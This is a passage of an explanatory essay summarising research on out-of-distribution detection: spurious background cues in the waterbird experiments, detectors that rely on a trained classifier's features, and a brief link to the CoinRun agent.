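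An unusual input can also look familiar because it contains the cue the system relies on. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, then showed them landscapes with no target bird. They set a detector to flag 5% of ordinary pictures by mistake. The detector missed 60% of the landscapes when the background had been uninformative in training, and 74% when the background had matched the bird 90% of the time. The results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

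The networks classified about 94% of the water scenes without birds as waterbirds. When the background matched the type of bird in 70% of training pictures, even the best of five detection methods missed 58% of the landscapes, which contained the misleading cue. It missed under 1% of pictures that had neither the birds nor the backgrounds.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this weakness is built into detectors that depend on a trained classifier. Such detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, and a new kind of input may produce neither. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what separates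 dogs from cats. Larger models and ordinary ensembles didn't solve the problem. Similarly, if the CoinRun agent's activations don't represent the coin, a detector that uses only those activations can't detect that the coin has moved.
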